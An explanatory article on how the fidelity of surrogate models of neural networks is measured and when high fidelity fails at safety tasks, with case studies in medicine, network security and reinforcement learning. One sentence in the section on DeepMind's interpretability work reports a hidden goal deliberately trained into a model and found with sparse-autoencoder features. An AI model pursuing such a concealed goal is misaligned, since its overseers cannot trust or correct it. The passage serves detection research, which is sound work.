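# When high-fidelity surrogate models of neural networks fail at safety tasks

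## Surrogate models and how their quality is measured

A surrogate model is a simpler or more accessible model that people study or run in place of a neural network. They use one when the original network is too large to inspect, too slow to test at length, or closed to outsiders, who can only send it inputs and see its outputs. They usually measure a surrogate's quality by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original network's on a stated set of inputs.

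A hospital might use a neural network to sort incoming patients into "admit" and "send home". An engineer fits a decision tree to the network, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in one of the two answers, and finds that the tree and the network agree on 99 of 100 test patients. The engineer then reads the tree to look for the network's dangerous errors, meaning seriously ill patients whom the network would send home. If there is exactly one such patient among the 100, fidelity is 99% whether or not the tree also sends that patient home. If it does, the faulty rule is in one of its branches and a careful reader can find it. If that patient is the one disagreement, the tree gives the right answer and contains no trace of the fault.

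### Kinds of surrogate and their uses

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable, mostly use decision trees and local linear models as surrogates. To build a tree, they label a large set of inputs with the network's answers and search for a series of questions that reproduces those labels. For a local linear model, they make many slightly altered copies of a single input, record the network's output for each, and fit a weighted sum of the input features to those outputs.

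A distilled student is a neural network, usually smaller than the original (the "teacher"), that is trained to imitate it. The student is often trained to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, so it also learns how close the other answers were to the top one.

Researchers build abstract models from a network's internal states. They run the network on many inputs, record its state at each step, and group similar states into a finite number of abstract states. The observed transitions between abstract states form an automaton, or a Markov chain if each transition has a probability. The review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the early form of this work, finite state machines that mimic networks with memory, as an active field since the early 1990s.

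A replacement model keeps most of the original network but swaps some of its parts for more interpretable ones. Researchers train each new part to produce the same output as the old part when given the same input. The new part often has many more internal features than the old one, with only a few active at a time.

The most familiar use for all of these is explanation, where a person reads the surrogate to learn why the network answers as it does. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes explaining a whole model, which takes a global surrogate, from explaining one outcome, which needs only a local surrogate around that input. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, listed several reasons for wanting such explanations: scientific discovery, the repair of incomplete theories, and validation in fields such as medical diagnosis,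 where users want to know how a system reaches its decisions.

In detection, the surrogate helps find inputs on which the network fails, or flaws in the network as a whole. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test of detection with planted flaws. The language model could only query the 32 clinical models, and it built a surrogate of each from the outputs. The median run took 16 minutes.

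In verification, someone proves that the surrogate has a property, for instance that no sequence of inputs leads an automaton into a forbidden state, and wants to conclude that the network has it too. This conclusion follows if the surrogate is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the network and possibly others. A surrogate fitted to examples is not guaranteed to be an over-approximation, however well it fits them.

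### Formulas for fidelity

Write $f$ for the original network, $g$ for the surrogate and $X$ for the set of inputs on which someone compares the two. When the outputs are class labels, fidelity is the share of matching labels:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For networks that output a number, such as a price or a risk score, the common choice is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

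$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x \in X} [f(x) - g(x)]^2}{\sum_{x \in X} [f(x) - \bar f\,]^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the network's mean output on $X$. A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that always returns the mean scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. In the clinical audit, the language model's surrogates of neural networks reached an $R^2$ between 0.923 and 0.958, which sounds close. The same surrogates differed from the networks by 0.269 on average in log-odds, enough to turn a predicted risk of 20% into one of about 25%.

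A normalized error is an alternative. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, divide each gap by the larger of the two outputs and subtract the average from 1:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{|f(x) - g(x)|}{\max(|f(x)|, |g(x)|)}$$

If the network predicts 10 and the surrogate 8, that input contributes 0.8.

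Where the network outputs probabilities over several answers, one can compare the whole distributions. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$D(f \,\|\, g) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{y} f(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{f(y \mid x)}{g(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so lower is better. It can rank surrogates quite differently from label matching. Suppose the network gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A surrogate that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 picks the same label, but its divergence is about 1.57. A surrogate that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 picks the other label, but its divergence is less than 0.001. The first surrogate is more useful for predicting the network's final decision, and the second is more useful for identifying which cases are difficult for the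 network.

Each of these scores is an average over $X$ (for $R^2$, a ratio of two averages), so it depends on the choice of $X$, which varies a good deal across the literature. Some researchers use held-out test examples. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores local surrogates by their root-mean-square error on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius of the input under explanation, and a different radius would give a different score. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) includes the "use set" in its formula for fidelity and recommends that anyone reporting a local surrogate also state how they drew the neighbourhood and what fraction of test cases got an acceptable fit. For $R^2$, the choice of $X$ also affects the denominator, which depends on how much the network's outputs vary on $X$. A typical error of 0.1 gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 if those outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5,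 but an $R^2$ of 0 if they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) requires a surrogate to reproduce every observation of the network made so far, rather than match it well on average. Even this stricter standard gives no guarantee for behaviour that nobody has observed yet. All of these scores also compare only outputs, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that, for language models, such comparisons do not settle whether two models rely on the same parts of the input.

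### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the truth. Fidelity is how often a surrogate's outputs match the network's, right or wrong, so the two measures can differ on any input where the network is wrong. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) used an algorithm called TREPAN to extract decision trees from networks. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases and the tree on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. Because the task has only two classes, these three figures determine how often both models were right, both were wrong, only the network was right, and only the tree was right.

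| Original network | Surrogate | Raises fidelity? | Raises surrogate's accuracy? | Share of heart-disease cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | Yes | Yes | 80.2% |
| Right | Disagrees | No | No | 4.3% |
| Wrong | Agrees | Yes | No | 13.9% |
| Wrong | Disagrees | No | Yes (with two classes) | 1.6% |

Anyone who reads the tree to find the network's mistakes depends on the third row. The network erred on 15.5% of cases and the tree repeated about nine-tenths of those errors, so a reader could find most of them in the tree. The same arithmetic gives a much worse result on another of Craven and Shavlik's data sets, where the task was to recognize promoters, stretches of DNA at which the reading of a gene begins. Fidelity there was lower, at 85.7%, and the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's errors. That percentage is rough because the counts are small (roughly 18 errors out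 of 44), but a reader who saw only the average fidelity would not have expected it to be so low.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, used this conflict to argue that the right measure depends on the user's goal. If a new input that the network gets wrong is added to the test set, extracted rules that copy the error lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou concluded that people who want an accurate and readable predictor should ignore fidelity and treat the network only as a tool for getting one, while people who want to understand the network should ignore accuracy. For the second group, a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad sign because it cannot be showing how the network works.

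*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found surrogates that had high fidelity to a regression network but failed to recover its advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the true values less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. Such a surrogate may still describe most of what the network does, but it leaves out the part that makes the network predict better than simpler models.

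### Stability and granularity

Stability is how little a surrogate, or the explanation drawn from it, changes under small changes to the input, sample or random seed. To measure it, Munoz and colleagues fit a shallow decision tree to the network's predictions, refit it on random resamples of the data, and divide the number of features that both trees use by the number that either uses. If each tree uses five features and they share two, the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. For a neural network trained to predict income from US census records, the average overlap was 0.189, even though the tree agreed with the network on 86.5% of people. Someone who treated the tree's features as the network's reasons would therefore have got largely different reasons from another resample of the same data.

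For local surrogates the usual comparison is between lists of feature weights. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, generates random variants of one input, weights each by its closeness to that input, and fits a simple model to the network's outputs on them. Since the variants are random, a second run can give a different explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, repeat the procedure $R$ times, obtain weight vectors $E_1, \dots, E_R$ and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

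$$\text{stability}(x) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<r'} \cos\big(E_r(x), E_{r'}(x)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the weights point in the same direction every time. The same paper uses a separate score, called regularity, for how similar the explanations of neighbouring inputs are.

Granularity is how finely the surrogate divides the network's behaviour. One measures it by counting the leaves in a tree, the states in an automaton, or the features in a linear or replacement model. In a task of recognizing protein-coding DNA, with 64 features and 20,000 examples, the TREPAN trees had an average of 10 questions and hence 11 leaves, or about 1,800 examples per leaf. They still agreed with the network on 92.4% of test cases. The measured granularity depends on what one counts, though, because TREPAN allows compound questions of the form "do at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold?", and those 10 questions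 contained 36 conditions.

Raising one of the three measures can lower another. A finer surrogate can follow the network more closely, and a tree with one leaf per observed input matches the network on all of those inputs. But each part of a finer surrogate is estimated from less data. Suppose an engineer records 20,000 steps of a network and groups them into 10 equally common states. If a state leads to a particular next state half the time, that probability is estimated from 2,000 observations, with a standard error of about 0.01. With 1,000 states, it is estimated from 20 observations and the standard error is about 0.11, so a fresh sample can change the model noticeably. A coarser surrogate is more stable but less able to follow the network. In the extreme, a surrogate that returned the same feature weights on every run would be perfectly stable whatever the network did.

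Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's experiments come close to that last case. They explained a network with four hidden layers on eight data sets, using either a linear surrogate or a neural decision tree, whose splits are softened so that gradient descent can adjust them. On California house prices, the linear surrogate had a stability of 0.999 and a fidelity ($R^2$) of 0.297, while the neural tree scored 0.973 and 0.960. The linear surrogate thus gave nearly the same explanation every time, but a poor one. On images of handwritten digits, switching from the linear surrogate to the neural tree raised fidelity from 0.243 to 0.577 but caused a larger loss of stability, from 0.980 to 0.816. Fidelity and stability do not always conflict, however. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored higher than the neural tree on both, with 0.998 against 0.990 for stability and 0.865 against 0.713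 for fidelity.

### Where the measures came from

These measures predate the current generation of networks and come from research on rule extraction, which tried to turn what a trained network had learned into readable if-then rules. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed the field on the premise that networks would not realize their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. Its framework, as Zhou sets it out, had four criteria. Fidelity and accuracy had the meanings they have now. Consistency, a form of stability, required that rules extracted in different training sessions classify test examples alike. Comprehensibility was measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, so it was a measure of granularity. These counts are a proxy for what a reader can follow, and *A Comparison Study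 on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* cites a later objection that fewer rules are not necessarily easier to understand.

Craven and Shavlik built the pursuit of fidelity into the extraction itself. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle: it can generate new inputs, ask for the network's label and so gather information where the tree needs it. At each step it expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

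$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node. This is a sensible way to raise average agreement quickly, and it puts common inputs first. A node that receives 20% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.02. One that receives 1% and matches on only 20% scores 0.008 and has to wait, perhaps for good, since the experimenters capped each tree at 15 questions to keep it readable.

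Craven and Shavlik also mention a different approach by Sebastian Thrun, who described in 1995 how to verify that a rule is consistent with the network itself but had no method for finding concise sets of rules.

Researchers have since proposed many more measures. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics in 362 publications on explainable AI into 41 groups under seven criteria, which still include fidelity and consistency. LUNA, a study of abstract models of language models, used twelve measures for that kind of surrogate alone.

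People who work with surrogates hold three views on how much fidelity scores matter. The first is that a surrogate is meant to match the original network, so higher fidelity on a broad enough set of inputs makes it better for every purpose. The second is that a surrogate should be trusted only for tasks on which it has been tested. A failure detector, for example, would be judged by the share of failures it catches, and an explanation by what its readers can correctly predict. The third and most cautious view is that any finding from a surrogate is only a lead until someone confirms it on the original network.

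## The case for maximizing agreement with the original network

People who hold that fidelity matters for every purpose argue that an engineer usually extracts one surrogate and hands it on before anyone knows all the questions that colleagues, auditors or doctors will want to answer with it. A score for one of those questions would be of little use for the next, but agreement with the network is relevant to all of them. Agreement is also easy to measure, because the network supplies the reference answers and nobody has to find out which patients were really ill. If an engineer draws 3,000 fresh inputs and the two models agree on every one, they can be 95% confident that the models disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs from the same source.

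The claim that findings carry over has an exact form. Let $A$ be any set of input–answer pairs, for example "a patient over 70, sent home". For inputs $x$ from the population behind the fidelity score,

$$\big|\Pr[(x,f(x))\in A]-\Pr[(x,g(x))\in A]\big|\;\le\;\Pr[f(x)\neq g(x)]\;=\;1-\text{fidelity}(g)$$

because the two probabilities can differ only through inputs on which the models disagree. If fidelity is 99% and 12% of all cases are patients over 70 whom the surrogate sends home, the corresponding figure for the network lies between 11% and 13%. The inequality holds for every choice of $A$, including choices nobody has thought of yet, and it tightens as fidelity rises. This is the best sense in which fidelity is a task-independent measure. It is little help with behaviour no more common than disagreement itself, such as the single dangerous error in the hospital example.

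*Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a similar idea to certify complex models. It combines a proven limit on the error of a simpler surrogate with a measurement of how far the surrogate and the complex model disagree on unlabelled inputs. This gives a limit on the complex model's error, which is tighter when the two models disagree less. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning over decision trees, states that users must assume high fidelity before they can treat conclusions about a surrogate tree as conclusions about the original model.

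A surrogate in perfect agreement with the original gives the same answer on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits Vidal and Schiffer with showing in 2020 that any random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, can be compiled into a single smallest tree with identical behaviour. But deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the models grow. Extraction from a neural network usually aims for high agreement on a sample of inputs instead.

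### Extracting a tree by querying the model

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) put this view into practice in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They argued that a data scientist can diagnose a complex model by inspecting a decision tree, as long as the tree approximates the model well. Their algorithm requires only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs.

It begins by fitting a probability distribution to the training inputs, in the form of a mixture of bell curves. The tree starts as a single leaf that always gives the model's most common answer. To find the best split for a leaf, the algorithm draws $n$ new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf and labels them with the model. It then compares splits of the form "feature $i$ is at most $t$" by their gain:

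$$G(i,t)=H(C)-H(C\wedge x_i\le t)-H(C\wedge x_i>t)$$

$$H(C)=\Pr[C]\,\Big(1-\sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of conditions on the path, and $H(C)$ is zero when the model gives the same answer to every input that meets them. The algorithm splits the leaf with the highest gain and repeats until the tree reaches a set size. Since $H$ includes the factor $\Pr[C]$, the algorithm tends to split first the leaves that common inputs reach, as TREPAN does.

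The new samples matter most deep in the tree. One test problem was a model of diabetes risk trained on data from 404 patients. Four levels down, an evenly split tree would have about 25 of those patients at each node, while the algorithm could draw 1,000 artificial ones.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm, which works from a fixed set of examples. Their trees had higher fidelity on all twelve additional problems they tried. Five of those involved neural networks:

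| Task | Fidelity measure | Model extraction | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Mean squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. When F1 measures fidelity, the network's own labels count as the correct answers. Most of the gains in the table are modest.

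The paper's theorem concerns stability. Let $T^*$ be the tree that the algorithm would grow with unlimited samples. For any $\epsilon, \delta > 0$, there is a sample size $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the extracted tree agrees with $T^*$ on at least $1-\epsilon$ of inputs. The proof assumes that the input distribution is smooth and bounded and that no two splits tie for best. Repeated runs should therefore converge on one tree, but that tree may be a poor match for the model if its size limit is too strict. The theorem gives no figure for $n$. Across ten trees extracted from the diabetes model, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes had identical splits with $n$ = 2,000, and 67% with $n$ = 20,000. For an older method that also generates its own inputs, the averages were 22% and 25%.

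Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues later provided a guarantee about the original model itself in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024). They adapted a tree algorithm so that, under specific conditions, the tree is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with high probability it disagrees with the model on at most a small, chosen share of inputs. They applied it to BERT-family language models and found occupational gender bias, in line with earlier studies.

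The surrogate for the diabetes model, a random forest, also revealed a problem that nobody had built it to look for. In the part of the extracted tree covering patients over 50 with high cholesterol, a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection moved the patient from high risk to low. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses had no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients who had them had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on lowering their risk. Both the forest and the data showed the effect, and patients in this group with no previous visit did have a higher risk than those with one. A clinic that followed the model could have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a simple ranking of features would have missed the problem.

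Bastani and colleagues also tested directly whether answers read from the tree were true of the forest. All four answers they checked were, compared with three of four for a rule list with lower fidelity. This is consistent with the view, though four questions are very few.

### Trustee and the classifiers that took shortcuts

The method's best results come from computer security, where researchers train classifiers to recognize attacks in network traffic. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, a tool for checking whether such classifiers have learned anything about attacks. Trustee trains a decision tree on a random part of the data, labelled by the classifier. It then adds the examples on which the tree and the classifier disagree, with the classifier's labels, and trains again, typically 50 times. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity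 and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most inputs. Trustee repeats this whole procedure about ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others.

In seven case studies, the fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00. Pruning made the trees easier to read but lowered their fidelity. One tree's fidelity fell from 0.99 to 0.94 when the researchers kept only its top three branches. Without pruning, the tree for a classifier of 13 kinds of attack had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to follow.

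The top of that pruned tree separated Heartbleed attacks from all other traffic by the size of the server's largest reply. When the researchers removed this feature, a measure of time between packets worked almost as well. They found in the recordings that the attacker's software had never closed its connections between messages, which inflated both numbers. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each message, and the classifier, another random forest, detected none of them.

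A decision tree with three questions, each about one byte, reproduced every test-set decision of a neural network that distinguished encrypted VPN traffic from other traffic. The bytes came from the headers at the start of each recording. Most of the VPN recordings lacked one header that the others had, so the same position held different kinds of information in the two classes. To validate the tree, Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 of the 784 bytes. The tree had led them to the right kind of fault, but it included far fewer header bytes than the network could use.

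### Repairing the data in netUnicorn

Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues later used Trustee's trees to repair classifiers (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023). They generated ordinary logins and password-guessing attacks on a university campus network and trained four classifiers, two of them neural networks, to tell the two apart. All four had a perfect F1 score on the campus data, but scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on traffic between commercial cloud servers.

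The trees for all four first tested whether a packet's time-to-live was at most 63. Time-to-live is a counter that each router lowers by one as it forwards the packet, so its value on arrival depends on the sender's starting value and the length of the route, not on whether someone is guessing passwords. The researchers inspected the campus network and found that its flat layout gave nearly all the machines producing ordinary traffic the same value. A classifier could treat any other value as a sign of attack, which explained why most of the errors on cloud traffic were false alarms.

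The researchers collected new data from a more varied mix of machines and retrained the classifiers, but performance improved only a little. The new trees first checked a different feature, the TCP window in the server's first packet, which is how much data the server is ready to receive. An overloaded server might well announce a smaller window, but the researchers judged this too weak a sign of an attack to decide almost every case. For the third data set, they made the attack tool open a new connection for every guess and added more ordinary traffic of more kinds. This time they found no obvious shortcut in the trees.

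| Classifier | F1 on cloud traffic, first data set | Second data set | Third data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (neural network) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

More data alone would not have done this. When the researchers enlarged the first data set using the same collection method, the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.57.

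The method was well suited to finding this fault because the fault influenced the classifiers' answers on most of the traffic. A tree could hardly reach high agreement without using time-to-live or a closely correlated feature, and time-to-live appeared in the first split. Trustee's pruning also favours common faults, because it keeps the branches that receive the most inputs. Jacobs and colleagues consider the pruned branches often the result of overfitting and safe to ignore for most purposes. Ignoring them is reasonable when a fault is this common, but risky when it is rare.

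Identifying the shortcut also relied heavily on human expertise, because someone had to know what time-to-live measures, suspect it, and trace its values to the layout of the campus network. The trees for four different classifiers were identical at the top, which suggests that they reflected a regularity in the data as much as the workings of any one classifier. LIME and a similar method called SHAP gave the same clue without a high-fidelity tree. Both ranked time-to-live first in all 100 of the cases that Beltiukov and colleagues sampled, although the researchers considered this insufficient to establish a shortcut without further work.

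### How defenders answer failures

Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*. By then, the group behind Trustee had examined nine models from eight published papers, all with F1 scores close to 1, and judged none of them credible. They write that a high-fidelity Trustee tree mimics the model's decision-making "for all practical purposes", but concede that decision trees cannot adequately mimic every model and that they have worked mostly on supervised learning in networking. The VPN experiment is hard to reconcile with their claim about high fidelity, because a tree with perfect fidelity was wrong about what would change the network's answers.

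The usual reply to such cases is that fidelity was measured on the wrong inputs. If the test set had included the altered VPN samples, the tree and the network would have disagreed on most of them and the fidelity score would have fallen. *Context-Adaptive Inference* accordingly recommends reporting where local and global surrogates disagree and flagging regions where the global one is unreliable. *ReasonX* gives each leaf its own fidelity estimate so that readers can see which rules to distrust.

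In other cases, such as the surrogates that Eshbaugh found to lose their network's advantage, the match was not close enough. One of them, for a network that predicts medical insurance costs, had an $R^2$ of 0.919. That leaves a typical gap of 0.29 standard deviations between surrogate and network, which is easily large enough to allow such a loss. A surrogate's root-mean-square error can exceed the network's by at most the size of that gap, so a close enough match would have preserved nearly all of the advantage.

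Newer surrogates can narrow such gaps. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that the local fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply as they added layers to the network being explained, and that the fidelity of ordinary decision trees leveled off or declined after two or three layers. Their neural decision trees kept a much higher fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that exact solvers for optimal decision trees could fit a model's outputs instead of the true labels, which would give the best available trade-off between fidelity and size.

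Defenders of maximizing agreement can also blame the level at which the surrogate was compared with the original. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a decision tree that agreed closely with the controller it imitated but allowed an overload spike in one test scenario. The paper's explanation is that the tree may not represent small variations in the grid's state finely enough. A finer tree might fix that, but the paper recommends hard limits on the tree's actions and a fallback to conservative operation, and it does not present the tree as certified for safety.

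*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison to a network's internal parts. It treats an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of queries about the network, which can include the effects of changing an internal activation. Fidelity is then how well those answers match the network's real behaviour. A surrogate with the right outputs but the wrong mechanism would score badly if the set included enough queries about internal changes.

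This version of fidelity can accommodate almost any failure, but somebody has to choose the queries (the paper's own phrase is "queries we care about"). That choice depends on what the surrogate is for, so the score now depends on the task. The reply is also much easier to give after a failure than before one. Jacobs and colleagues could not have found the VPN tree's error by raising its fidelity on their test set, because its fidelity there was already perfect. They found the error by altering the traffic and running the original network again.

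## The case for judging a surrogate at its task

Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose the hospital uses its decision tree in place of the network. If the tree sends home a heart-attack patient whom the network would have admitted, the patient may die. If it admits someone with a sprained ankle whom the network would have sent home, the hospital loses a bed for a night. Both errors lower fidelity by the same amount, so people who hold the second view build and score a surrogate according to the errors that matter for its task.

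Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, applied this idea to explanations in general. They call an evaluation application-grounded when people do a real task with the explanation, such as doctors diagnosing patients. The evaluation tests whether the explanation helps them find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less, and the baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps. A less demanding evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formal quantity, such as fidelity, as a proxy. They thought such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, and they listed matching proxies to applications as an open problem.

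The question was still open nine years later. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, a broader term for agreement between an explanation and the model, and 11% as including a user study. The authors accept that faithfulness is usually necessary, but do not think it is enough. An explanation can describe a model's decision correctly but be useless to the person affected, for example if it says that the decision would change if they were younger. They propose that researchers keep automatic scores but first show, for each task, that a better score goes with better performance by the people doing it.

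Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, reports a similar change of mind. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of active features. The team found designs with lower reconstruction error but could not tell from the error how useful the features were. It learned more by testing the features on tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The features did help researchers discover things they had not been looking for, such as a hidden goal that others had trained into a model.

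### Weighting disagreements by their cost

In reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions that earn reward over a series of steps, the harm done by a disagreement can be defined exactly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used this definition in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* to turn such networks into decision trees. Bastani had also worked on the 2017 tree-extraction method, which aimed only for agreement with the network. The new algorithm, VIPER, was meant to produce trees that could replace the network and be verified with existing tools.

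Let $V(s)$ be the average total reward from state $s$ onward if the network makes every choice. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the first action is $a$ and the network makes every choice after that. The loss of a surrogate $g$ in state $s$ is

$$\ell(s,g)=V(s)-Q(s,g(s))$$

The loss is zero wherever the surrogate agrees with the network or disagrees harmlessly. When the loss is summed over all the steps of a game that the surrogate plays, the average total is exactly the reward that the surrogate gives up compared with the network, whereas fidelity has no such relation to reward.

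A state is critical if taking any action other than the network's loses all later reward. In cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart balances a pole, these are the states where the wrong push lets the pole fall.

VIPER extends an older algorithm called DAGGER, which lets the current tree play, records which action the network would have taken in each state that the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. DAGGER treats all the examples alike. Before each round of training, VIPER draws a new sample from the data, in which the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

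$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's weight is the loss from taking the worst action in that state. It is used in place of the actual loss, which depends on what the next tree will do. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded states have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The 10 states make up 1% of the original data but about half of the new sample, so a tree that gets them wrong now has a high training error. The tree-growing algorithm stays the same.

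Bastani and colleagues also proved a bound on the lost reward that grows in proportion to the length of the game if the surrogate is accurate in critical states. The earlier bound for DAGGER can grow with the square of the length. Their proof requires a kind of surrogate that is easier to optimize than a decision tree, so the weighting is only a heuristic in VIPER, which uses decision trees.

### A game in which fidelity picks the worse surrogate

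The same paper constructs a game in which the surrogate with higher fidelity earns nothing. When the game length is $T = 30$ steps, the player starts at square 0 of a corridor of 19 squares, numbered −9 to 9. A prize of 30 lies below square −8. Square 9 holds a prize of $30-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, say 29.5. Square −9 is an empty dead end. The game ends when the player reaches either prize or the dead end. The network moves left eight steps, goes down and collects 30.

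Suppose that the surrogate has to be extremely simple, and can only go left every time or right every time.

| Surrogate | Steps on which it disagrees with the network | Fidelity over 30 steps | Total loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 96.7% | 30 | 0 |
| Always right | 9 | 70.0% | 0.5 | 29.5 |

The first surrogate copies the network until it reaches square −8, the one critical state on its path, where it walks past the prize. The second goes the wrong way from the start, but its first eight disagreements lose no reward, because the network could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time. Only the last step, onto square 9, loses any reward. The table counts steps after the end of the game as agreement, since there are no choices left to make. As the game gets longer, the first surrogate's share of disagreements, $1/T$, shrinks towards zero, while the second's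 approaches a third. (The paper's proof gives the second share as $1-1/T$, which does not shrink towards zero either.) Fidelity therefore favours the first surrogate more and more strongly in longer games, even though it is the worse of the two.

This is consistent with the inequality that supports maximizing agreement, because the inequality applies to separate answers on a fixed population of inputs, whereas a controller's answer changes which inputs come next. The example also depends on the surrogate being too simple to agree with the network everywhere. A surrogate with room for one more rule could copy the network completely, so there would be no need to choose which disagreements to accept. But most readable surrogates of large networks have to leave something out.

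### Smaller trees for the same reward

Bastani and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21 and the original network always scored 21. The trees received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image.

| Pong score | Smallest VIPER tree (nodes) | Smallest DAGGER tree (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
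| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The smaller tree was also faster to check. It took less than 3 seconds per game state to compute how far the state could change before the perfect VIPER tree chose a different action, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the perfect DAGGER tree.

Other researchers have since found limits to the method. In *DiPRL*'s experiments (2026), VIPER's tree matched its network on cart-pole but scored 164 to the network's 283 on a lunar-landing task, and 0.55 to its 0.97 on a task that involves finding a key and opening a door. A likely reason, suggested by *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), is that a small tree can waste its limited capacity imitating a complicated policy when a simpler one would earn more. Weighting the examples reduces this waste, but the tree still learns to do the task the network's way.

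The underlying idea has held up better. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, build a surrogate from many linear controllers, each covering one region of states. They add regions where the surrogate's actions have the lowest value by the original network's estimates. On a lunar-landing task, this method used 56 controllers on average and had a return of 155, while placing regions at random used 152 and had a return of 161. The network's return was 162. On a harder task, walking on two legs, the method used 117 controllers instead of 364 and had a higher return, 226 against 195, but both were far below the network's 313.

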